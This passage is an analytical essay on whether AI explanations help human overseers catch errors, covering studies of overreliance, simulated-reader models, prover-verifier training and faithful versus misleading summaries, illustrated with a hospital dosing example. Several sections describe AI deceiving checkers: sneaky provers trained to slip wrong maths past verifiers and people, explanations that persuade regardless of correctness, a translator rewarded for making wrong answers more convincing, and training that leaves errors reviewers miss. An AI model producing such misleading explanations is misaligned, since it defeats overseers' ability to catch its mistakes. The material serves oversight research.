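Average accuracy can hide whether explanations help people catch AI errors, which is the effect an overseer should care about most. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong. Because the system was right in 73% of cases, explanations would improve average accuracy unless they lowered it by more than 17 points in the other 27%. A hospital that looked only at the average could therefore adopt explanations that made its doctors worse at catching errors.

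Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, found a similar problem outside the laboratory. In their study, 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 proposals for improving access to health care, submitted to a competition run by MIT Solve. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw both the recommendation and GPT-4's written reasons.

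Evaluators with AI help were more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it advised rejection. The conference abstract reports an increase of 19%, while the working-paper abstract by Lane and Boussioux (2025) reports 19 percentage points, which is probably the intended figure. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of a later version, reports a similar gap, with agreement rates of 54% without AI and about 75% with it.

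In an earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), the written reasons made no difference when GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal on objective grounds, which an evaluator could verify. When the grounds were subjective, such as the quality of an idea, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 points more often if they also saw reasons. Experts and non-experts responded similarly. This roughly fits the account based on the effort of checking, because evaluators have no quick way to check a fluent opinion about a proposal's promise.

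The evaluators who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for rejection overrode it more often, particularly when they had its written explanation. But they may have clicked more because they already doubted the recommendation, so this doesn't show that encouraging people to read closely would lead to more overrides.

In a 2026 version of the study, recommendations without reasons brought evaluators' decisions closer to those of an expert panel, but recommendations with reasons did not (Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). The reasons made evaluators stricter but no better at telling good proposals from bad ones. Evaluators who read them were more inclined to follow mistaken advice to reject, so they turned down more proposals that the panel would have kept. Okoone adds that they also let through fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected.

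The opinion of the four experts on the panel is a reasonable benchmark, but it does not settle which ideas would have worked. The versions also differ on whether recommendations with reasons were better than no AI. The 2025 conference abstract reports that both AI groups outperformed people working alone. All versions report that adding reasons increased compliance but did not improve quality.

Stricter judging makes a competition reject some promising ideas. A hospital may be willing to accept more false alarms about drug doses, but it should choose that tradeoff deliberately. If it measured only how often the pharmacist agreed with the agent, it would not know it had made the tradeoff.

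### How much to show

True but irrelevant details are an obvious thing to cut from explanations, and there is direct evidence that they do harm. In an experiment unrelated to AI, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026, *Fooling Yourself*) asked people to work out which of two possibilities was true from a series of clues. Some clues were equally likely under both possibilities, so they should have changed nothing under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs. For example, someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that a dosing change is safe has odds of 4 to 1. A detail that is just as likely to appear with a dangerous change as with a safe one multiplies those odds by 1, so they stay at 4 to 1.

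People often revised their beliefs anyway, in a way consistent with treating the two possibilities as equally likely. The person at 80% would slip towards 50% after reading a sentence with no bearing on safety. This happened most often when the useless clues were part of a story and less often in an abstract problem about drawing from urns. It almost disappeared when the story replaced those clues with explicit statements that there was no information. In simulations by Albertazzi and colleagues, such revisions made beliefs less accurate and delayed decisions. An agent could therefore weaken a reviewer's justified suspicion with a vivid and entirely true account of how it did the work.

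Moving material to an optional second layer does not ensure that anyone will read it. Alex Chan of Harvard Business School had people act as loan officers and review real applications for $10,000 loans with help from an AI system. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) reports that the participants often chose not to see why the system had rated one applicant as riskier than another, although the explanation might have shown that race or gender had affected the rating. They skipped the explanation more often when their bonuses depended on borrowers repaying.

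This complicates the result from the maze tasks, where paying people more for correct answers reduced overreliance. A loan officer who earns a bonus when loans are repaid also wants accurate predictions, but learning that a prediction depends on race could force her to choose between the money and her conscience. In the cost-benefit account, this moral conflict is a reason not to read an explanation, in addition to the effort of reading it. Anything an overseer must know to reject an output therefore belongs on the page she can't avoid seeing.

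The experiments support shortening an explanation by removing text that supports an answer but doesn't help the reader test it. In the DeepMind study, that meant the reasoning and the verdict. For the competition, it would mean GPT-4's opinions about promise. Shortening also helps when checking the remaining text is faster than doing the task. But adding selected quotations made the search results more useful, and people who solved LSAT problems did better with several sentences of reasoning than with a single number. In both cases, the added text reduced how much checking the reader had to do.

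By this standard, the pharmacist's page should omit the agent's claim that the new doses are "99% safe" and any paragraph about how carefully it worked. It should include a column beside the twenty past patients showing the dose from the hospital's table, so that she doesn't have to look each one up. If the comparison then takes ten seconds per patient instead of thirty, she can check sixty patients in her ten minutes and is more likely to see one whose kidneys failed between admissions. After a year of such reviews, she may be faster without the column. The hospital could test whether it still helps by planting a few bad doses and comparing how many she catches with and without it.

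## How to fit an explanation to its reader

A hospital could design the pharmacist's page by trial and error, planting bad doses and keeping the version that helps her catch the most. Each version would take hours of pharmacists' time to test, and the tests might need repeating when the agent proposes a different kind of change. Researchers have looked for methods that need fewer human tests. Some build a mathematical model of the reader to predict which explanation will work. Others train the AI system to write explanations that a weaker checker can verify.

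### A simulated reader

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) describes CoXAM, a simulated reader of two common kinds of explanation for AI systems that sort things into two classes, such as edible and poisonous mushrooms. In a "weights" explanation, the reader multiplies each attribute by a given number and adds the results, and the sign of the total determines the class. A "rules" explanation is a decision tree, in which the reader compares one attribute at a time with a threshold and follows the matching branch.

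Rawshan and colleagues began by asking 24 students to think aloud while they used both kinds of explanation, and identified seven strategies. With weights, some students did the arithmetic roughly, while others ignored the numbers and remembered only which attributes counted for or against a class. When asked to change an attribute so that the AI would give a different answer, some students repeated their previous change.

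CoXAM imitates these strategies using three components. The first is a memory that stores what the reader has seen as chunks, which are small records such as "alcohol: threshold 11". A chunk's activation is ln(Σ tⱼ^(−1/2)), minus a penalty for a poor match with what the reader is trying to recall, plus random noise, where tⱼ is the time since the reader's jth use of the chunk. The reader can recall the chunk only if its activation is above a threshold. Without the penalty and the noise, a number read once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of ln(0.1), or −2.3. If the reader also read it 4 seconds ago, its activation is ln(0.6), or −0.5. Each weight takes up one chunk, but each junction of a decision tree takes up several, so a reader has more to forget with a tree.

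The next component turns what the reader sees or recalls into a choice. The simulated reader gathers noisy evidence until it has enough for one class, a process psychologists call drift diffusion. The chance of choosing the class the evidence favours is 1/(1 + exp(−2ae/ν²)), where e is the strength of the evidence, a is effort and ν is noise. If e is 0.5 and ν is 1, doubling a from 1 to 2 raises this chance from 73% to 88% but makes the decision take more than three times as long.

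CoXAM chooses a strategy by its value, V = U − γT, where U is the chance that the strategy gives the right answer, T is the time it takes, and γ is how much the reader minds spending time. CoXAM counts one second for reading an item and two for each sum. Rawshan and colleagues trained a small neural network on four other datasets to learn which strategies tend to have high value. When people could see either a tree or weights for data about wine, CoXAM chose to trace the tree because that took 9.1 seconds, while a slightly more accurate weights strategy took 11.1.

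Rawshan and colleagues compared CoXAM with 340 people who tried to predict an AI system's answers. Some explanations gave the rules of a decision tree, and others gave weights. On the mushroom data, people given rules predicted correctly 78.7% of the time when they could see them, but 63.9% from memory. People who had learned weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. Neither kind of explanation was better overall. People working from memory did better with weights than with rules on the wine data (72.3% against 63.9%). When people could see the explanation, they did better with rules than with weights on the mushroom data (78.7% against 65.6%).

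CoXAM reproduced most of this pattern. Across 12 conditions, its accuracy correlated with people's at 0.91 and typically differed from theirs by 1.8 percentage points. On the harder task of changing an attribute to alter the AI's answer, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical difference was 5.5 points.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because Rawshan and colleagues adjusted three of CoXAM's settings to fit each participant's answers and then compared it with the same participants. The results show that CoXAM can describe how people behaved, but a designer needs to know how new readers will do with a new explanation, which is harder to predict. CoXAM is also much better at matching group averages than individual choices. The reported fit implies that it typically gave about a 60% probability to the answer a person chose, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

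CoXAM represents limits of memory, time and effort. It leaves out expertise and most biases, and it cannot yet process an argument in prose. It simulates people predicting an AI system's answers, not judging whether those answers are right. A pharmacist who could predict every dose the new software would give might still approve a dangerous one if she didn't know it was dangerous. Rawshan and colleagues acknowledge that modelling such judgements would require some account of trust and a second mental model that represents the truth. They recommend using CoXAM to narrow down designs before a human study, for example by finding how many attributes an explanation can include before readers start doing worse.

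### How much a reader chooses to check

In the CoXAM model, readers save time by choosing easier strategies. *Beyond the Black Box*, a *Management Science* article, presents a more abstract model in which the reader decides how much attention to give to checking. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt give the formulas in its *Electronic Companion*.

Suppose an AI system labels each software change safe or unsafe. With probability θ, the system is good at the case in hand and its label is right. Otherwise the label is no better than a coin toss. The reader can't tell which, but an explanation can give her a clue. It looks convincing with probability ξ if the system is good at the case, and with probability 1 − ξ if it isn't. An explanation with ξ = ½ gives her no information, while one with ξ = 1 lets her know for certain whether the system is good at the case.

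The reader then decides whether to investigate for herself. In the model, her mental effort is the amount of uncertainty she removes, and λ is the penalty for each unit of effort. If she investigates, she stops when her chance of being right reaches e^(1/λ)/(e^(1/λ) + 1). If she is already surer than that, she accepts what she believes without investigating.

In an example with invented numbers, a rested pharmacist reaches 90% accuracy when she investigates (λ ≈ 0.46). Half the changes she sees are safe, and the system is good at 60% of cases. Without an explanation, the system's label makes her 80% sure, so she investigates and reaches 90%. If she gets explanations with ξ = 0.9, a convincing one makes her 97% sure, and she accepts the label without checking. An unconvincing one leaves her only 57% sure, and she has to work about twice as hard as before to reach 90%.

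A rushed colleague reaches only 75% accuracy by investigating (λ ≈ 0.91) and uses a system that is good at 40% of cases. The table compares the two pharmacists and shows overreliance and underreliance as shares of all cases.

| Reader and explanation | Accuracy | Accepts a wrong label | Rejects a right label | Average effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, none | 90.0% | 8.8% | 1.3% | baseline |
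| Rested, ξ = 0.9 | 93.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 14% less |
| Rushed, none | 75.0% | 22.5% | 2.5% | baseline |
| Rushed, ξ = 0.9 | 82.5% | 11.3% | 6.3% | 53% more |

The explanations make both pharmacists more accurate, but the rested one spends less effort and the rushed one spends more. Boyacı and colleagues prove that explanations can have these effects in general, and that effort can rise when the reader is short of time, the task is complex and she doubts the system. They also prove that better explanations reduce overreliance but make readers reject correct answers more often. Weak explanations change neither. With ξ = 0.6, the rested pharmacist is never sure enough to skip her investigation, so she is still right 90% of the time and spends about 4% less effort.

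In this model, a more informative explanation never lowers accuracy, but many of the experiments on overreliance found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. The model assumes that readers know exactly how good a clue the explanation is, which helps explain the difference. If the system produced a convincing explanation every time, and the rested pharmacist still treated it as a clue with ξ = 0.9, she would never check anything. Her accuracy would fall to 80%, which is lower than with no explanation. A language model that writes fluently whether or not it is right could easily have this effect.

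The model represents limited attention and the reader's choice of how to use it. It leaves out memory and systematic errors in judging explanations, and it treats expertise only as reducing the effort of paying attention. A hospital could estimate ξ by having pharmacists rate explanations of changes already known to be good or bad. If they rated both kinds equally highly, showing the explanations would probably do more harm than good.

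### Breaking a review into small checks

A reader without enough attention to investigate everything might do better with several easier checks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a person who questions an AI system one detail at a time. The person accepts the system's claim once enough checks pass, and rejects it if a check fails or the budget of checks runs out first. The person's reliability on each check depends on their effort, their expertise and the check's mental load, while fatigue limits how many checks they can do.

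Zhang and colleagues use the example of checking a large multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers. Redoing the multiplication is laborious. A known shortcut, Freivalds' check, multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. Each check catches a wrong product at least half the time. With the mental loads they assume, five checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, while redoing the whole multiplication with the same total effort does not.

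Each extra check is another chance to reject a correct claim by mistake, so more checks are not always better. Suppose a person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, and her slips are independent of one another. After five checks, she accepts a wrong product at most 3.5% of the time and rejects a right one up to 9.6% of the time. After ten checks, she accepts a wrong product at most about 0.1% of the time but rejects a right one up to 18% of the time. If her total effort is fixed, adding checks also leaves less effort for each one, so she will make more slips.

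Small checks are useful only if each has a good chance of exposing a fault. If the dosing software violates one of its 200 requirements, checking one at random has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the violation. The pharmacist would have to check 190 of the 200 for a 95% chance. Splitting an argument can also hide how its parts fit together. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw one step of an argument, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Their own simulations used language models in place of people, so nobody has yet measured the human error rates that the method needs.

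### What an evaluator believes the AI did

A reader may also answer carefully but misunderstand what she sees. In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by asking people to rate videos of it. Sometimes the hand only hovered between the camera and the ball, but people thought it had grasped the ball and rated it highly, so training rewarded the hovering.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modeling what the evaluator believed. If developers knew a rater thought the hand was holding the ball, they could treat the high rating as approval of grasping, not hovering.

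In this theory, people think about behaviour in terms of features, such as "the ball is in the hand". A person's rating of a behaviour is the sum, over all features, of how strongly they believe the feature is present times how much they value it. The behaviour's true value is the same sum, but with whether each feature is really present in place of the person's belief.

For example, suppose there are two features, "near the ball" and "holding the ball". A rater sees the hovering hand, believes both features are present and gives it 11 points. A naive method would assign 11 points to hovering. A method with the right belief model would assign 11 points to the two features together, without yet determining how to divide them. If the rater then gives 1 point to a hand that is clearly near the ball but not holding it, being near must be worth 1 point and holding the ball 10. The hovering hand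 is only near the ball, so hovering is worth 1 point.

Lang and Forré prove that ratings completely determine a person's values when the person's beliefs about the examples cover every combination of features that can occur. They also show that developers may not need to know exactly which features a person thinks in, because a richer set can be enough if some linear formula translates it into the person's features in a way that fits the person's beliefs. They suggest looking for such a set inside large AI models, but their work is purely theoretical.

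This method models an evaluator's false beliefs, whether they come from a blocked view or a lack of knowledge. It doesn't model how memory, time or fatigue produce those beliefs, so it treats a rater's first video and her five-hundredth alike. It also corrects the interpretation of feedback without improving the explanation. A belief model might help with both. If the agent's designers could predict that the pharmacist would assume the software uses the latest kidney result, they would know that her half page most needed a sentence correcting that assumption.

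### Provers and verifiers

The other approach is to train an AI system until a weaker checker can tell its correct work from its incorrect work. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call such work legible in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. Legible work only has to let a reader judge whether the solution is correct, and need not reveal how the system found it.

An experiment at OpenAI used grade-school maths problems. A large language model, the prover, wrote a solution to each problem, and a small model, the verifier, scored how likely the solution was to be correct. The verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. For each problem, the prover was told either to be helpful, by writing a correct solution that the verifier would accept, or to be sneaky, by writing an incorrect one that it would still accept.

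Each round of the game has two phases:

1. Kirchner and colleagues train the verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, so that it learns to give the right one a higher score. The pairs include solutions by helpful and sneaky provers from earlier rounds.
2. They then train the prover on different problems, using the new verifier's scores as part of the reward.

The prover writes several solutions to each problem, and its reward for each one depends on how far that solution scores above the group's average. In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores 2 points above average earns 2 points, and an equally convincing wrong solution loses 2. The sneaky role reverses these rewards. In either role, a solution that scores at or below average loses 1 point.

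The verifier is trained from scratch each round, but its training data include the tricks that fooled earlier verifiers, so the sneaky prover must find new ones. OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), gives an example. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. After one round, the sneaky prover calculated that 5 × 9 is 36. After three rounds, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three to get Shawna's age, which made her father 75. Someone in a hurry could easily miss the second mistake, because the arithmetic is right and only the multiplier is wrong.

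Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game has the desired result. They assume that the verifier moves first, the provers respond as well as possible, and a prover can produce any solution. Under those assumptions, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the helpful prover is always right, the verifier always accepts its solutions, and no wrong solution can fool the verifier. Real neural networks do not meet these assumptions, so experiments are needed to test whether the method works for them.

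Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness ahead of convincing the verifier. With this reward, the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different writing styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the mistakes. A hospital's reviewers could make a similar error if every bad change they had seen came in the same clumsy format.

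### What the human checkers could see

To test whether people benefited too, Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, allowing 45 seconds per solution. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, they had about 16,000 judgements.

For comparison, they trained another prover solely to get correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became mostly unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those of the less trained model. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds of the game progressed. By the end, they could judge them about as well as the original model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

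This is good evidence that training against a small verifier can help people catch ordinary mistakes. The evidence about deliberately misleading solutions is much weaker, because the main human test did not include the sneaky prover. Only a ten-person pilot study did, and participants became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. If the decline is real, the training also produces a model that gets better at misleading people.

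The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness. The difference is the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses from being trained to be checkable. OpenAI reports that the game achieved about half the improvement of training for correctness alone. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained only for correctness, a tax of about 20 percentage points.

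Whether it is worth accepting lower accuracy to make errors easier to catch depends on what happens to the mistakes. Consider a hospital that can safely discard any answer its reviewers reject. If a model is right 60% of the time and reviewers catch 90% of its errors, they miss 4 wrong answers in every 100 answers. If a model is right 80% of the time and reviewers catch half its errors, they miss 10. With these invented catch rates, the less accurate model is safer, but the hospital gets fewer usable answers from it.

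### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and a second could write it up for checking, and that their measurement might therefore overstate the tax. Kim and Lee tried this by training one model, the solver, only to get answers right. They then froze the solver and trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them.

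The translator also has two roles, a faithful one in which it must keep the solver's answer and a sneaky one in which it must argue convincingly for a wrong answer. The sneaky translator receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it. As in the original game, the verifier trains on faithful and sneaky solutions from earlier rounds.

On 1,024 test problems, the results were as follows.

| Model | Right answers |
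|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. But the comparison with the ordinary game may overstate the new method's advantage. Kim and Lee note that the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which could partly explain its poor score. They also used smaller models than OpenAI did.

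Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but those qualities can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator nearly always preserved the solver's answer. Kim and Lee acknowledge that in their theoretical game, even the faithful translator is meant to trick the verifier when the solver is wrong.

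They altered the reward in their experiments to discourage this. If the solver's answer is wrong, the faithful translator loses more points the more convincing its solution is. But a solution that scores below average loses 2 points, which is more than a convincing one can lose when only four are compared. The translator therefore still does better by making a wrong answer slightly more convincing than average. A safer design might let the translator report that it found no sound argument for the solver's answer. A pharmacist could find that report more useful than a neat half-page explanation.

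### Explanations that help readers predict

Prover-verifier training needs problems with known answers. Nobody has a list of correct dosing policies to train on, but a hospital can observe what its software does. Developers can therefore use another kind of training, in which they score an explanation by how well it lets a reader predict a system's behaviour.

Researchers have used this idea to explain individual neurons, units in a neural network that respond more strongly to some inputs than others. An AI assistant writes a description of what makes a neuron respond. A second language model uses only the description to predict how the neuron will respond to various texts. The closer the predictions are to the neuron's real responses, the higher the description scores. The researchers then train the assistant on the best descriptions. One such assistant, built from a model with 8 billion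 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), outperformed the much larger GPT-4 at this task.

A similar test could involve people. An overseer would use an explainer assistant, then answer questions about what the AI system did or would do in a new case. An assistant would be good if its users answered correctly. The users' memory, knowledge and biases would all affect the score.

The scores depend heavily on which questions designers choose. Suppose one explanation states only that the software follows the hospital's dosing table, and another adds that it uses the kidney result from the patient's last admission. If 2 of 100 test patients have had kidney failure since then, the pharmacist can predict 98 doses correctly with the first explanation and all 100 with the second. The scores are almost equal, although only the second explanation shows her that the software may use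 an outdated result. If half the test patients had recent kidney failure, the scores would be 50 and 100. Designers therefore need to include many cases in which a fault would matter, and finding those cases may be harder than writing the explanation.

Predicting behaviour is also different from judging it, as it was with CoXAM. The pharmacist can do both here because she knows that an old kidney result is dangerous. A programmer with the same explanation might predict every dose correctly without noticing a problem.

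### Whether a small model can stand in for a person

Human tests are slow and expensive, so most of this training uses a language model in place of the reader. The main evidence that this works comes from Kirchner and colleagues, whose human checkers found a prover's solutions easier to judge after it had trained against a small model. But the checkers were judging school arithmetic, which they already understood, so the result may not carry over to subjects in which the reader lacks expertise.

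The verifier's size also mattered. The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the prover filled its solutions with repeated promises to define useful concepts. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow, though the evidence that people struggled comes from the flawed pilot. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better training settings would have helped. Still, a designer can't assume that making a verifier weaker makes it more like a person.

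Small models and people also have different weaknesses. A small verifier has less knowledge and weaker reasoning than a large one, so it can partly stand in for a reader with limited knowledge and skill. But it processes every word of a long solution, and its performance doesn't decline from fatigue. It also learned from thousands of solutions labeled with the correct verdicts, whereas the human checkers never found out whether they were right. The pharmacist may understand kidneys better than the small model but have much less time. An explanation from a system trained against the model might cover basic pharmacology she doesn't need and still be too long for her to finish.

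A developer could test a small model as a stand-in for human readers by giving both the same solutions and comparing which errors each one misses. Equal accuracy would not be enough, because if both missed 20% of errors but not the same ones, training against the model would remove the errors the model misses and leave many of those that people miss.

The two approaches could also be combined. Rawshan and colleagues suggest training a neural network to imitate CoXAM's decisions and then using that network to improve explanations. Such a verifier would reproduce people's tendency to forget thresholds and avoid long calculations. For now, it could process only weights and decision trees, so it couldn't help with an agent's 200 steps of prose and code.

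## When a simplified explanation misleads

An AI system that writes for a reader with ten minutes has to leave out most of its reasoning, and it may have to state some things inexactly. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) argues that this is unavoidable, because no explanation of a practical AI system that performs well can be both interpretable and completely faithful to what the system does. A half-page explanation for a pharmacist will therefore always differ from the 200 steps behind it, and although most of the differences won't matter, one could kill a patient.

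A simplified explanation is faithful if it leads the reader to the verdict the full explanation would support, however much it leaves out.

### Omission, idealisation, persuasion and deception

An omission from a summary is harmless when the missing material would not have changed the reader's decision. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends giving up completeness rather than fidelity, which means leaving things out but keeping the rest accurate. But a half-page summary that omits step 150 could follow this rule, with every sentence true, and the pharmacist would still approve software that uses an old kidney result.

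Readers also fill gaps with their own assumptions. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) investigates whether people notice when an explanation lacks information they need, or invent assumptions to infer it. The pharmacist would probably make such an assumption about the kidney result.

An idealisation is a known falsehood that aids understanding. The usual example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as if they never interacted. At low pressure and high temperature, their interactions have almost no effect, and ignoring them lets a student see which factors matter. Philosophers dispute whether such falsehoods add to understanding or are merely convenient.

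Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends common explanation methods such as LIME, which approximate a complicated model's behaviour around one decision with a simple weighted sum. The sum might show, for example, that an applicant's debts counted most against a loan. Critics call the results rationalisations because the simple model works differently from the original and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher accepts both points, but replies that people still learn about gases from the gas law, which also misdescribes how gases work and sometimes gives wrong answers. On this view, a falsehood is more likely to be an idealisation than a mere mistake if it simplifies the account, signals which factors make no difference, and focuses attention on the pattern of interest.

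Fleisher treats these only as signs, and a bad simplification can show at least some of them. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) describes a nitrogen pollution model built by RIVM, the Dutch health institute. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This simplification overstated the share of pollution that came from farms, and later versions dropped it.

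Sullivan uses the philosopher Michael Strevens's theory that a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the result. She adds that the ideal gas law succeeds partly because its users know enough physics to see where it is false. Someone reading an AI system's summary usually doesn't know enough about the system to see where the summary is false, so a simplification that would be fine for the system's developers could mislead a pharmacist.

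Persuasion is an attempt to get the reader to accept a verdict. Everything it says can be true, and the verdict may be right. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) contrasts it with explanation, which should give people grounds for deciding whether to trust a system without compelling them to trust it. One sign of persuasion is that the text would have been just as convincing if the output had been bad.

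Deception gives the reader a false belief, usually on purpose. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) describes how someone could do this by overstating, understating or omitting features so that people become more confident in a wrong prediction. It is often hard to tell whether an AI system misled the reader on purpose. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026) cites a study in which over-simplified responses were the most frequent deceptive behaviour (53.64%), and observes that the same methods can be used to assist and to deceive. The pharmacist doesn't need to know whether the agent meant to mislead, because a misleading half page is equally dangerous either way.

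### Three summaries of one change

Summaries should therefore be judged by their effect on the reader, whatever the author's motives. The definition of faithful simplification suggests asking whether the pharmacist would reach the same verdict if she could work through the full account.

The imagined pharmacist who does this has unlimited time, understands the code and forgets nothing. She has the same aims as the real pharmacist and applies the hospital's standard of acceptable risk. This ideal reasoner is only a standard of comparison, and the half-page explanation is still written for the real pharmacist.

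Suppose the agent's summary leaves out forty steps about renaming variables and reformatting log files. The summary passes because none of these steps affects a dose, so the pharmacist would make the same decision if she read them. Leaving them out may even improve her judgement, since people tend to revise their beliefs after reading irrelevant details.

When a summary rounds a number, the size of the error matters less than how close the true figure is to the point where the verdict changes. Suppose the agent rounds doses to the nearest 10 mg, so 148.6 mg becomes 150 mg. If the hospital's limit for that patient is 160 mg, the pharmacist will accept the dose either way, so the summary is still faithful even though the figure is false, and the rounded figure is easier to compare with the table. But the agent would also round 154 mg to 150 mg, and if the limit were 150 mg, the summary would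 hide an overdose. Rounding moves a figure by at most 5 mg, so it is safe for any dose more than 5 mg from the limit and risky for closer ones.

Finally, suppose the agent leaves out step 150, the doubtful one. An account that omitted only this step would be 99.5% complete and entirely true. The summary still fails, because the pharmacist would approve a change she would have rejected after reading everything.

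Often the agent will know only that something might be a fault. Whether it can omit that doubt depends on how much risk the hospital accepts. Suppose the hospital rejects any change with more than a 1% chance of producing a dangerous dose. A single doubt that carries a 0.1% chance would not alter the verdict, but twenty independent doubts of that size would, because together they carry a chance of about 2% (1 − 0.999²⁰). A summariser that considers each doubt separately will drop all twenty, so it has to check the combined risk of everything it leaves out.

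### Right verdicts that prove too little

The criterion for a faithful summary is too easy to meet if we apply it to one summary at a time. If 5 in every 100 changes are flawed, a system that always writes "this change is safe" will summarise the other 95 faithfully. We should therefore judge how the system summarises across both safe and flawed changes.

Sullivan describes two tests for simplified models of AI systems. The first requires the simplified model e to give the same output as the original model b for every input, or e(x) = b(x) for all x. A model can pass this test without identifying the features that mattered. The second, which Sullivan calls elimination, applies to a single decision. Removing any set Y of supposedly irrelevant features from the full set X must leave the decision unchanged, so that b(X − Y) = b(X). Sullivan thinks a good explanation may need to pass both tests,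 and knows of no experiment that has tested for elimination. On the first test, the best method in one comparison agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time.

Elimination is stricter than the verdict criterion. Suppose step 90 raises a doubt about doses for children and step 95 answers it. A summary that omits both steps leaves the verdict unchanged, so it is faithful by the verdict criterion. But it fails elimination, because removing only step 95 would leave the doubt unanswered and lead the pharmacist to reject the change. The verdict criterion seems more sensible for a reader with ten minutes, provided the answer at step 95 is sound. That condition matters a great deal, because a reviewer should be looking for weak answers to real doubts. The agent could compromise by listing each answered doubt in one line.

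A summary can also produce the right verdict for a bad reason. If the half-page summary leads the pharmacist to reject the change because the code is "poorly tested", the developers may add some tests and resubmit it with the old kidney result still in place. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) raises the general problem that if we judge explanations by their usefulness, "spectacularly inaccurate or deceptive explanations" might pass. Fleisher's account of what people are owed is stricter. A bank fails to respect an applicant's right to an explanation if it tells her that her income was too low when something else caused the refusal. This seems true even if the refusal was correct.

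So the criterion needs a second condition, that the full account supports the reader's main reason for her verdict. The rounded dose then still passes, but the complaint about testing does not.

### Who could apply the criterion

To tell whether a summary is faithful to the full account, someone has to know what the full account supports. For the dosing software, a pharmacist and a programmer could work through all 200 steps in a week and compare their verdict with the one a colleague reached from the half page. If they did this for 59 randomly chosen changes and found no mismatch, the hospital could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the agent's summaries mislead (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049). This assumes that they find every fault and that the agent can't tell which changes they will audit.

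An easier test is to plant faults and see whether the pharmacist, reading only the agent's summary, rejects the change for the right reason. This test covers only the kinds of fault that people think to plant.

Neither method works if no person can follow the full account. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examine one such case, a plan to have AI agents research how to make their successors safe. The agents would ultimately estimate the chance that the next system is scheming, or pursuing a hidden aim. The evidence might fill more papers than people can read, and some arguments might use concepts that people don't have.

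Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense the papers into a few new ones that people can check. Developers would score the condensed version by how well a separate agent could predict the original papers' conclusions from it. This is close to the verdict criterion, but with an AI system in place of the human reader, and the AI might work out a conclusion from hints that a person would miss. If the score is an average, a version that loses one crucial conclusion out of 200 could also score 99.5%. Even a perfect score would mean only that the condensed version matches the originals, including their mistakes.

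One proposal is to test oversight methods on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. To test summaries this way, developers would give non-experts a summary and treat the experts' verdict as correct. This is probably the best available test, but developers would have to assume that a method that works for non-experts on problems experts can judge also works for experts on problems nobody can judge. When nobody can follow the full account, there is still a fact about whether the summary is faithful, but people can only estimate it.

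### What training does to errors

The difficulty grows when developers train an AI system on people's judgements of its work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors left after such training will be concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even if the system isn't scheming, because training discourages the errors reviewers notice but rewards the ones they miss as if they were correct answers.

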